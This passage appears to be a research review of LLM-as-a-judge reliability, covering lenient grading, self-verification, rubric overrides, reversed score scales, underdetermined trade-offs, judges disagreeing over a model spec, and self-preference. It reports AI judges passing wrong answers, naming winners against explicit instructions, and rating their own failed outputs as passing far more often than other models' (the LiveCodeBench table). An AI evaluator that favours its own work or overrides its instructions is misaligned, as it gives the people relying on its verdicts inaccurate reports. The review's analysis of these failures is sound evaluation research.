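Judges without references are usually too generous, which suggests that they don't rely only on comparison with their own solutions. If they did, they would be harsh on hard questions, since a judge with a wrong solution would fail every right answer and most of the wrong ones. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to credit incorrect answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though this is the study's highest figure and shouldn't be read as typical. The changes generally agreed with human judgments on the subset that people had checked.

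Other studies also found more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, researchers at the National University of Singapore had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges recognized more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, wrong acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors. Some of the correct solutions they rejected used unusual notation or methods.

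This leniency probably arises partly because the judge reads the candidate's reasoning before settling on an answer. A judge can then adopt the candidate's mistake, as GPT-4 did with the bookshop sum. Persuasive reasoning should make this more likely, and Zhou and colleagues found that judges had more trouble catching stronger models' errors. Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The weaker models' solutions more often contained contradictions or other visible errors, while the stronger models' solutions followed coherently from an early mistake.

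### What a model's approval of its own answer is worth

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, measured how much we learn when a model approves its own work. Three small models attempted each mathematics problem four times. When a model's four answers disagreed, a checker marked each different answer as sound or flawed. The checker was either the model that had written the answers or gpt-oss-120b, a larger OpenAI model.

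The researchers summarized each checker's approval with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of right answers approved / share of wrong answers approved.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small models approved 57.0% of their right answers and 36.5% of their wrong ones, for a ratio of 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that approval was unrelated to correctness. The ratios on two harder sets were 1.3 and 1.1. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratios on the three sets were 47.5, 11.8 and 48.9.

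Multiplying the prior odds that an answer is right by this ratio gives the odds after approval. In the GSM8K problems used for development, an answer that only one of the four attempts reached was right 9.7% of the time, which is odds of about 0.107. Approval by the model itself raises the odds to 0.107 × 1.6 = 0.17, or a probability of about 15%. Approval by gpt-oss-120b raises them to 0.107 × 47.5 = 5.1, or about 84%. The ratio would have to exceed 32 to justify choosing that answer over one that the other three attempts agreed on.

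The results matched this calculation. When the small models' own verdicts could overturn the majority answer, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points on the three sets, though the 2.2-point drop could be due to chance. With gpt-oss-120b as the checker, accuracy rose by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points.

The small models often looked at the right evidence and still missed their mistake. In one problem, Sara earns $4 each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. The model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

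This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a model checking its own work. The outside checker was much larger, came from a different model family and had been trained to reason, so its advantage may come more from its ability than from its independence. The small models had also given several different answers to each problem, so they had no single solution to compare the candidates with.

### Whether hard questions are simply hard to grade

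A question's difficulty may make a judge both fail to answer it and grade responses to it badly, even if the judge never compares them with its own solution. Even a simple comparison of scores can mislead, because other models tend to fail the same questions as the judge.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges grade answers by three other models. They reported F1, a score that combines the share of passed answers that are right with the share of right answers that pass. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-405B's F1 as a judge was 88.8% on questions it had answered correctly itself and 32.7% on those it hadn't.

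But F1 depends heavily on what share of the candidate answers are right. Suppose a judge always passes 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Its F1 is 89% if four-fifths of the answers are right, but 46% if one-fifth are.

Lin and colleagues therefore separated the cases by whether the candidate's answer was right as well as by whether the judge had solved the question. Most judges graded right answers well and wrong ones badly, whether or not they had solved the question. After controlling for the candidate's correctness, the researchers found only a weak link between solving a question and grading it accurately. This is evidence that these judges did not grade mainly by comparing answers with their own, because judges that did so consistently would have failed right answers to questions they had got wrong.

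When the researchers gave each judge its own answer as a reference, the correlation between solving and grading rose by an average of 0.35. This suggests that judges can grade by comparison with their own solution, but do it much more consistently when the prompt sets up the comparison. Prompts that tell a judge to solve the problem first therefore call for care. They help on questions the judge can solve, but on the others they lead it to compare responses with its own wrong answer.

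The pairwise results from Krumdick and colleagues avoid the F1 problem, because every pair contained one right and one wrong response. The responses could also be graded, since the same judges did well once human references gave them the right answer. We can't tell from these results whether the judges' own wrong solutions misled them or they had no means of checking. A judge that always preferred the response matching its own wrong solution would have a kappa well below zero on such pairs, and one that guessed would be near zero. No judge was clearly below zero without a reference, so being misled can't be the whole explanation.

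The errors that Zhou and colleagues found fit the comparison account better. They defined difficulty by how often a range of models solved each problem. As problems got harder, judges passed fewer right answers, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. If difficulty only made verdicts noisier, we might expect both to get worse. A judge that compares answers with its own solution would show this pattern, because a wrong solution of its own conflicts with every right answer and most wrong ones. Judging by the 39.1% figure, mistaken solutions cause a large share of the wrong rejections on hard problems, though probably not most of them.

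Shared mistakes should also make a judge accept wrong answers from models that resemble it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models from four families. The more one model's solutions resembled another's, the more often it accepted the other's wrong answers. Resemblance was measured over the whole text of a solution, including its style, so the result doesn't show that agreement on the final answer was the cause.

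A more direct test would give a judge two equally plausible wrong answers to the same question, one of which matches the judge's own answer. None of these studies ran that test. So far, the evidence supports the idea that judges wrongly reject some correct answers to hard questions because they compare them with their own solutions, while general leniency probably explains many of the wrong acceptances.

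### What a correct reference repairs

A judge with a correct reference doesn't have to solve the problem to grade an answer. In single grading, Qwen-2.5-7B with human references had an overall kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for the much stronger GPT-4o without them. An earlier study, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), also reported that models with a reference could accurately grade answers to questions they had failed themselves.

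The benefit depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that judges added more value in mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as producing it, so references probably matter most for facts the judge doesn't know. They also work best when only one answer is acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of this gain was mechanical, because the right answers under review repeated the reference. For summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference seemed to make the judge wrongly flag more correct sentences, though the increase depended on the scoring method.

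*Judging the Judges* (2024) found that judges were lenient even when given reference answers, and that many sometimes marked answers wrong that matched the reference word for word.

The two studies test different conflicts, which may explain why GPT-4o gains so much from references here but so often rejected answers that matched the swapped references in the study by Lee and colleagues. Krumdick and colleagues used correct references and questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, so its prior was probably weak in many cases. Lee and colleagues replaced well-known facts with false answers. With the original references, their judges usually followed the reference even when it differed from their own answer.

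The references also gave the judges different amounts of help. Those from Krumdick and colleagues contained full solutions, so a judge that had dropped a minus sign could find its mistake by reading the steps. A reference that is only a name, such as "Bing Russell", gives the judge no reason to change its answer. A judge can therefore accept a correction to a solution it got wrong and still reject a false reference about something it knows well.

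The hardest case for a judge lies between these two, where the reference is correct but the judge is confident in a wrong answer. Krumdick and colleagues didn't measure the judges' confidence, so their results don't show how often such a judge would keep its own answer despite seeing a correct reference.

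## When the rubric says one thing and the judge prefers another

A reference answer gives the judge one thing to match, but a rubric takes more interpretation. The judge has to decide what each criterion means, how well the response meets it and what score that corresponds to. If it gives an overall verdict, it also has to combine the criteria. Its own preferences can influence any of these steps.

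Judging by a rubric can go wrong in three ways. A judge may keep scoring the same way after a criterion changes. It may read the score scale by habit, treating 5 as good even where the rubric defines 5 as bad. Or it may fill a gap in the rubric with a preference of its own, such as valuing detail over brevity. Filling a gap isn't an override, because the rubric has no instruction on that point.

In *Judging the Judges*, which shares its title with the 2024 study of lenient judges, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) describe what looks like a plain override of a rubric. One ethics question is whether anyone may overrule a girl who won't give her sick mother bone marrow. The rubric requires a clear statement that nobody should. GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 out of 5 to a response arguing that overruling her can be justified, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave the same response 1.96.

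General leniency explains GPT-4o-mini's rating at least as well as a preference for the response's moral view does. In about a quarter of 25,600 graded responses, the two judges in a pair disagreed strongly, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. The prompt also called for one overall rating and listed the criteria without weights or the label "essential", so GPT-4o-mini had the criterion that the response broke but no indication of how much it should count.

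### Reversing the criterion or the response

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge responds to changes in a criterion. They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with responses from two small models, Gemma and Llama. Another small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote one criterion per conversation to reverse its meaning. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then graded the same response against the original and reversed versions.

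In a separate test, the criterion stayed fixed while Mistral-7B wrote one response to meet it and another to violate it. The judge graded both.

| What changed | Valid pairs | Flipped as expected | "Not met" both times | "Met" both times | Flipped the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (Gemma's responses) | 1,000 | 16.8% | 82.4% | 0.8% | n/a |
| Criterion (Llama's responses) | 999 | 32.2% | 64.7% | 3.1% | n/a |
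| Response | 493 | 37.7% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 17.8% |

Bagaria and colleagues expected the verdict to flip in every pair and concluded that the judge often ignores both the criterion and the response. But the verdict need not flip when a criterion is reversed, because a response can fail both the criterion and its reversal.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is still high on the first drug, and a criterion requires the response to name a suitable second drug and a correct starting dose. The entire response is "Ask your doctor whether to change your medication."

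| Criterion | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| Names a suitable drug and a correct starting dose | not met |
| Names an unsuitable drug or an incorrect dose | not met |
| Does not name a suitable drug with a correct starting dose | met |

The second and third rows are both natural ways to reverse the first, but only the third guarantees a flip. The researchers checked by hand that Mistral-7B's versions reversed the intended meaning, but either kind of reversal could pass that check.

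The unchanged verdicts fit this explanation. Nearly all were "not met" both times, as we would expect from weak responses that leave things out. For Gemma's responses, the judge had marked at most 133 of the 1,000 original criteria as met. The judge marked both versions as met, which would be a mistake for either kind of reversal, in only 8 of Gemma's pairs and 31 of Llama's.

Some of the "not met" pairs are probably still real failures. A judge may mark a criterion "not met" because the response is poor, even when the criterion describes exactly that fault. HealthBench's standard grading prompt, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reproduces, warns against this by telling the judge to report whether the criterion is met, "and not whether the response is good or not". The reversal test can't show how many verdicts came from this mistake and how many were right.

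The reversed responses make a cleaner test, because the judge should pass one response and fail the other. Based on the counts in the paper, it passed 59% of the responses written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it. This is poor, but it doesn't look like the result of a fixed belief about the criterion, because a judge following one would give both responses the same verdict. This judge gave different verdicts in 56% of pairs, and in about a third of those it passed the violating response and failed the other.

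Wrong-way flips suggest noise in either the judge or the responses. Mistral-7B may not have written what the researchers asked for, although they checked these pairs by hand. The paper also lists a sampling temperature of 1.0 for all model queries, which makes outputs vary between runs, and it doesn't report repeated verdicts on identical inputs. The results give good reason not to use a 7-billion-parameter model for this job, but they provide little evidence about the strongest judges.

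Other studies suggest that judges do respond to the content of their instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) changed a safety policy from strict to lenient, and between 32% and 71% of verdicts flipped, almost all in the right direction. Some responses are acceptable under both policies, so not every verdict should have flipped. But moving the policy's exceptions elsewhere in the text, which shouldn't matter, also changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

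A high flip rate doesn't prove comprehension either. In a rule-reversal test in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B outscored Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper warns against ranking the judges by these scores, because in that test set a judge could get the right label just from whether the rule was worded as a permission or a prohibition.

A verdict can also change when the criterion and the response both stay the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared grading one criterion at a time with grading several in a single prompt. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria. Each response had up to ten criteria, and only 36% of responses got the same verdict both ways on all of them. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so random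 variation explains little of the disagreement. The other criteria in the prompt seem to affect the judge's verdict on each one.

### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier, based on the small language model PubMedBERT, to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the response. Its balanced accuracy on HealthBench ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses. Always guessing the more common verdict would score 0.50.

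The researchers argue that it shouldn't be possible to predict the correct verdict from the criterion alone, and take the result as a sign that the wording may influence the judge. But even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, nearly any chatbot tells a worried user to see a doctor, but far fewer give the correct starting dose of a particular drug.

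Criteria that describe faults add to the effect. *RubricHub* (2026) reproduces an example from the HealthBench prompt in which a user asks whether smoking is good for you and the assistant says no. The criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information", so the right verdict is "not met". Most responses to easy questions lack this fault, so a classifier can learn that "fails to" usually means "not met". Bagaria and colleagues found "fail" and "not" more often in criteria that the judge marked "not met". Those criteria were also longer on average, and longer criteria often contain more requirements.

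The classifier therefore shows that someone could guess many verdicts without reading the response, but not that the judge guesses them this way. Bagaria and colleagues recognize that differences in difficulty could explain the result, and they ran the reversal tests to rule this out. Given the problems with those tests, a better check would be to train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts. If it predicted those equally well, its ability to predict the judge's verdicts from the wording would not be evidence that the judge is biased.

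### Renumbering the score levels

Many rubrics use a scale from 1 to 5 and define each number in words. The numbers are only labels, so swapping them shouldn't change which description the judge chooses. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing the numbers and keeping the descriptions, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent".

Suppose a judge's assessment of a summary is good but not excellent. It should give the summary a 4 on the normal scale and a 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 6 − 2 = 4. If the judge defaults to the normal scale and gives a 4 both times, its reversed score converts to 2, and the two verdicts disagree.

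Judges also vary between runs, so the researchers graded everything twice on the normal scale and calculated:

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and converted reversed scores.

The table gives results for six of the seven judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries.

| Judge | Two normal runs | Normal and reversed | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
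| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points |

Rounding explains the small mismatches. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 are about equally robust when measured by agreement between normal and reversed scores. But Gemma almost always reproduces its own scores when the normal-scale run is repeated, so the reversal accounts for much more of its disagreement than of GPT-5.4's.

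Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the deficit was positive in 34 of 35 combinations. It was larger than 2 points, the margin the researchers allowed for noise, in 30 of them, and in 25 of those 30 the confidence interval was entirely above zero.

This is evidence of override, because the rubric defines each number clearly. The prior is an expectation that high numbers are good, not a belief about the response. The override is only partial. A judge that ignored the new labels completely would agree with its normal scores only on summaries it had rated 3, so agreement of 65% to 82% suggests that these judges usually use the labels. The measure counts a one-level change the same as a change from excellent to very poor.

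Kim and colleagues ran both the normal and reversed scales twice with GPT-4o-mini to check whether the unfamiliar scale simply made the judge erratic. On the summaries tested, its scores agreed 90.2% of the time between normal runs, 86.6% between reversed runs and 65.0% across the two scales. The reversed scores were nearly as repeatable as the normal ones, so the disagreement across scales came mostly from consistent differences in the judge's ratings.

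The effect was usually smallest for criteria that a judge can check against a text. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit for consistency, which asks whether the source article supports the summary's claims, and their largest for coherence or relevance, where the judge has more room for its own standards. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with its largest deficit for consistency. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a criterion is more robust when the judge has an external text to check against, but safety criteria with fairly explicit wording were also badly affected on another benchmark.

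The deficits on SummEval ranged from 2.7 to 24.9 points across judges given the same prompt, so the choice of judge clearly matters. This conflicts with *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics that separates biases that come from the judge from those that come from the prompt. The survey attributes the effects of score labels to the prompt and argues that changing the judge doesn't help with biases of this kind.

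Rating scales can affect research findings as well as individual scores. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. Changing the rating scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points.

### When the rubric doesn't determine a winner

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, study rubrics that list criteria without explaining how to trade them off. In their example, a user asks how to get to campus. Answer A is to walk or take the bus, with a note that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B is one short recommendation. The table shows which criteria each answer meets (1 for met, 0 for not met) and two possible sets of weights.

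| Criterion | A | B | A − B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers two ways to get there | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Says something about price | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Commits to a single recommendation | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Is no longer than a dozen words | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With the first weights, A's lead is 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.40. With the second, B leads by 0.40. The rubric allows both sets of weights, so a judge that picks either answer has added a preference of its own.

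Pan and colleagues turn this into a general test. They calculate A's lead under every set of weights that the rubric allows and note the lowest and highest values:

- If the lowest value is above zero, the rubric determines that A wins.
- If the highest value is below zero, the rubric determines that B wins.
- Otherwise, the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

In the travel example, the interval runs from −0.40 to +0.40. The rubric writer could settle the matter by requiring a weight of at least 0.30 for each of the first two criteria. Together they would then make up at least 0.60 of the total, and A would always lead by at least 0.20.

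The researchers built the TradeoffBench benchmark to see what judges do in such cases. In its most controlled test, the judge sees which answer is better on each of five criteria, but not the answers themselves. It also gets a rule for combining these results. An answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on at least one criterion, the judge must reply "underdetermined". The prompt forbids inventing weights or counting which answer wins more criteria.

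Six open-weight judges without reasoning named a winner anyway in 1,345 conflicts between criteria, at rates from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B). These are not conflict items in the earlier sense. All six got every other case right, including 2,566 with a clear winner and 289 ties.

These verdicts clearly violate the instructions, under which the right reply is "underdetermined" when the criteria don't determine a winner. This part of TradeoffBench therefore shows judges overriding an instruction, even though its subject is rubrics that don't determine a winner.

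But many of the verdicts don't seem to reflect a preference between the answers. When Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the judges chose the same answer both times in only 577 of the 2,233 conflicts in which they had originally named a winner, or about a quarter. GLM-4-9B chose the same position both times in 766 of its 1,345 conflicts. All 577 stable choices went to the answer that won more criteria, even though the prompt had banned deciding by majority.

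Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. Three models with reasoning turned on, including two of the original six, broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts and got all the clear wins and ties right. Without reasoning, the same three models made hundreds of stable majority choices under the same settings. A judge that reasons can evidently apply such a rule when it has the criterion scores.

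Reasoning doesn't make up for a missing rule, however. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for 400 cases. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. Without any rule for trade-offs, it named one in 176 cases (44.0%), even though its own criterion scores conflicted every time. In 119 of these, or 29.8% of the 400, it didn't state the preference behind its choice.

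The rubric doesn't determine a winner here, so GPT-6.1-sol didn't override it by choosing one. The user may even want it to choose. But someone reading the verdict can't tell that it depends on a preference missing from the rubric. The two versions of the prompt also asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole change from 0% to 44.0%.

An explicit rule also can't prevent disagreement about how answers score on each criterion. Pan and colleagues used 23 pairs of open-ended answers on which four human raters agreed about how the answers compared in helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In every pair, each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion. Told to name a winner only if it was worse on no criterion, GPT-6.1-sol still named one in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Every one of these verdicts followed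 the rule when applied to the judge's own criterion scores, but those scores differed from the humans'. Having ordinary code combine the scores therefore helps only to a limited extent, since the code would still use the judge's scores.

People differ in the same way. Their overall choices nearly always fit their own criterion scores, but they often score the criteria differently from one another. For 2,707 comparisons, the researchers applied the same rule to human criterion scores and compared the result with one rater's overall choice. The rule disagreed with that choice 0.6% of the time when it used the rater's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average scores of the three other raters.

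Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, offer a way to look for unstated preferences when a judge gives both criterion scores and an overall verdict. Their measure, schematic adherence, is the share of variation in the overall verdicts that the criterion scores can explain. The calculation, described in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), fits one model that adds up weighted criterion scores and another that also allows interactions between them, and keeps the better fit.

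The figures range from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the calculation uses whatever weights fit best, it doesn't penalize a judge for having unusual priorities. A value of 0.10 means that even the best weights leave 90% of the variation unexplained. That variation could come from unstated preferences, random error or both, and the measure doesn't separate them. A high value doesn't prove good grading, since GPT-4o-mini had the highest adherence and also gave the bone marrow response nearly full marks.

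### Judges that disagree about one specification

AI companies publish long documents about how their models should behave, and researchers use them as rubrics when judges check whether responses comply. These documents contain many broad principles that can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three frontier judges of that year the complete OpenAI Model Spec. Each judge checked the same 5,000 responses by OpenAI models to requests that force a trade-off between two values.

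Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the responses, with an average of about 72%, but judges with these flag rates would agree on about 52% by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two judges, was therefore only 0.42.

The judges' explanations show how their readings differ. One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 rated the response compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it non-compliant because deliberately leaving out well-established theories conflicts with factual accuracy.

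On another request, the two judges switched roles. The model had declined to reveal a bank's loan-approval algorithm and given a simplified example instead. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted this as educational, but o3 flagged it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. One judge simply being stricter than the other can't explain both cases. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the principles, not to oversights.

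The judges' disagreement is mainly evidence that the specification is ambiguous. We can't say that either judge overrode it when both readings are defensible, although each may have chosen the reading that suited its own values. The requests were also designed to be difficult, so the judges probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

The choice of judge can still greatly affect the results. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests on which all five OpenAI models broke the specification, as a sign of problems in the specification itself. Among the requests where the models' responses differed most, they found such violations in 9.7% by majority vote of the judges, and in 49.4% when a flag from any one judge was enough.

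*SpecEval* (2025) found smaller differences in overall scores, with two judges' scores for the same model and specification differing by at most slightly more than 0.09. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most permissive judge and GPT-4.1 the strictest, and each slightly favored its own outputs under its own company's specification. Similar averages can still hide substantial disagreement. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had flag rates only one point apart but disagreed on 23% of responses.

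Broad terms are one source of the problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an OpenAI rubric for political bias that uses phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". People from different political traditions understand these phrases differently, so a judge has to choose a meaning before it can apply them. Even a term with one agreed meaning can have unclear boundaries, leaving the judge to decide borderline cases.

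Judges agree much more often when the criteria are specific. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a software design benchmark, collected nine language-model judgments on each of 39,698 response-criterion pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84, twice the figure for the OpenAI specification, though the tasks are very different, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the wording of the criteria. On a smaller sample, a single judgment agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed.

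*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small judges could grade about as consistently as frontier ones when they had a rubric. Once the rubric included the official answer, removing the detailed criteria and score levels made no measurable difference. The official answer may have made the criteria redundant, as the paper concludes, but judges that made little use of the criteria would produce the same result. The finding therefore doesn't show that judges would follow a criterion that conflicted with their preferences.

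## Self-preference and how much of it survives controls

Judges can also misapply a rubric because the text under review is their own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than equally good outputs by others. It leads to an override when the rubric or reference answer settles the verdict but the judge favors its own text anyway. For example, if a criterion forbids commas and the judge's own text contains one, the right verdict is "not met", however good the rest of the text is.

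But a judge that passes its own bad answer may pass everyone else's too, so measuring self-preference requires checking how the same judge treats an equally bad answer by another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, made this comparison for a range of mostly open-weight judges. Averaged over 50 combinations of judge and dataset, the judges voted for their own losing answers about 39% of the time and for other models' losing answers about 34% of the time. Most of the apparent self-preference was therefore ordinary error, although some large judges favored their own losing answers by a wide margin.

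### Why a judge might favor its own text

One explanation for self-preference is that the judge recognizes a text as its own and rates it higher for that reason. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, since more capable models may both recognize their own text better and favor it more.

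Judges may also prefer their own text because it is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to every word it reads, and its own text consists largely of words it finds probable. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) attributed self-preference to this effect. If so, the judge doesn't need to know who wrote the text, and it should also favor text from other models that write the way it does.

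The judge may also still hold the belief that produced the error, for example when it compares answers with its own wrong solution. It would then accept the same mistake no matter who wrote the answer.

Early studies also had a simpler problem. A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own, so researchers can't tell whether a high rate of votes for itself reflects bias until they check which answers were better.

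### The same judge on another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier studies with an added control. In each trial, the judge compares its own answer with an opponent's. The researchers kept the trials in which the judge's own answer was the worse one, according to an answer key, code tests or, for open-ended tasks, other language models. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that had also lost to that opponent, and ran the comparison again. Self-preference is the difference:

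excess = probability of voting for its own losing answer − probability of voting for another model's losing answer.

In 2,261 comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own losing response with an average probability of 37.6%, compared with 32.7% for other models' losing responses. The difference is 4.9 points, so 87% of the apparent self-preference would have occurred regardless of which model wrote the response.

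Roytburg and colleagues describe their overall figure of 89.6% in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, they call it the share of self-preference covered by the results that stay statistically significant, which would mean most self-preference survives. In the introduction, they call it the average share that the judge's uncertainty accounts for, which would mean most self-preference disappears.

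The data support the introduction. The main table gives the percentage by which the control lowers each apparent rate, such as 87% for Qwen2.5-7B, and these percentages average 89.6% over 50 of the 54 rows. Including the other four rows, which cover news summaries judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, would raise the average to 93.5%. Some percentages exceed 100 because the judge preferred other models' losing answers to its own. Averaging the rates instead avoids percentages over 100 and gives a similar result: 4.8 of the 38.8 points, or 12%, remain after the control.

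The excess varied widely around these averages. It was significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 rows and zero or negative in 21. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it grew with the size of the judge in two model families.

| Judge | Votes for its own losing answers | Votes for others' losing answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 |
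| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.8% | 39.5% | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |

The control matches answers only by whether they lost, so the losing answers can still differ in quality. This matters most for the news summaries, the task on which Panickssery and colleagues first reported self-preference. GPT-4 chose its own losing summaries about half the time and other models' losing summaries about two-thirds of the time. But the other models included DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, which are newer than GPT-4, and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. The result therefore casts doubt on the original finding but doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

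The main control also doesn't account for the judge's beliefs. Another model's wrong answer may differ from the judge's own, in which case the judge has no reason to accept it. In an appendix, Roytburg and colleagues therefore kept only the controls that reached the same final answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, general knowledge and code, eight of the eleven judges then showed no excess. The other three were large models, with excesses of 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B.

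Agreement on the final answer can't explain the excess for those three judges, so something in the wording or the reasoning must account for it. The exact size of the excess is less certain because the appendix is inconsistent with the main table. For example, Gemma-2-27B has an average excess of −6.8 points in the appendix with all controls included, but small positive excesses on all three datasets in the main table.

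### Criteria that code can check

Pombal and colleagues looked for self-preference in rubric grading, using criteria that a program can verify. They first measured how often a judge marks a failed criterion as met, and then compared its own outputs with those of unrelated models:

overestimation ratio = share of its own failed criteria marked as met / average share of unrelated models' failed criteria marked as met.

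Suppose a judge's own outputs fail 100 criteria, and it marks 30 of them as met. When it grades outputs from three unrelated models, it marks 10%, 20% and 30% of the failed criteria as met, an average of 20%. The judge is therefore 30 / 20 = 1.5 times as likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the output is its own. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

One of the benchmarks was LiveCodeBench, where models write programs and hidden tests check them. Each test became a criterion, giving 5,685 criteria for 177 problems. The judge had to work out whether a program would pass each test, and running the program gave the true answer. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. The table shows seven of the twelve judges.

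| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

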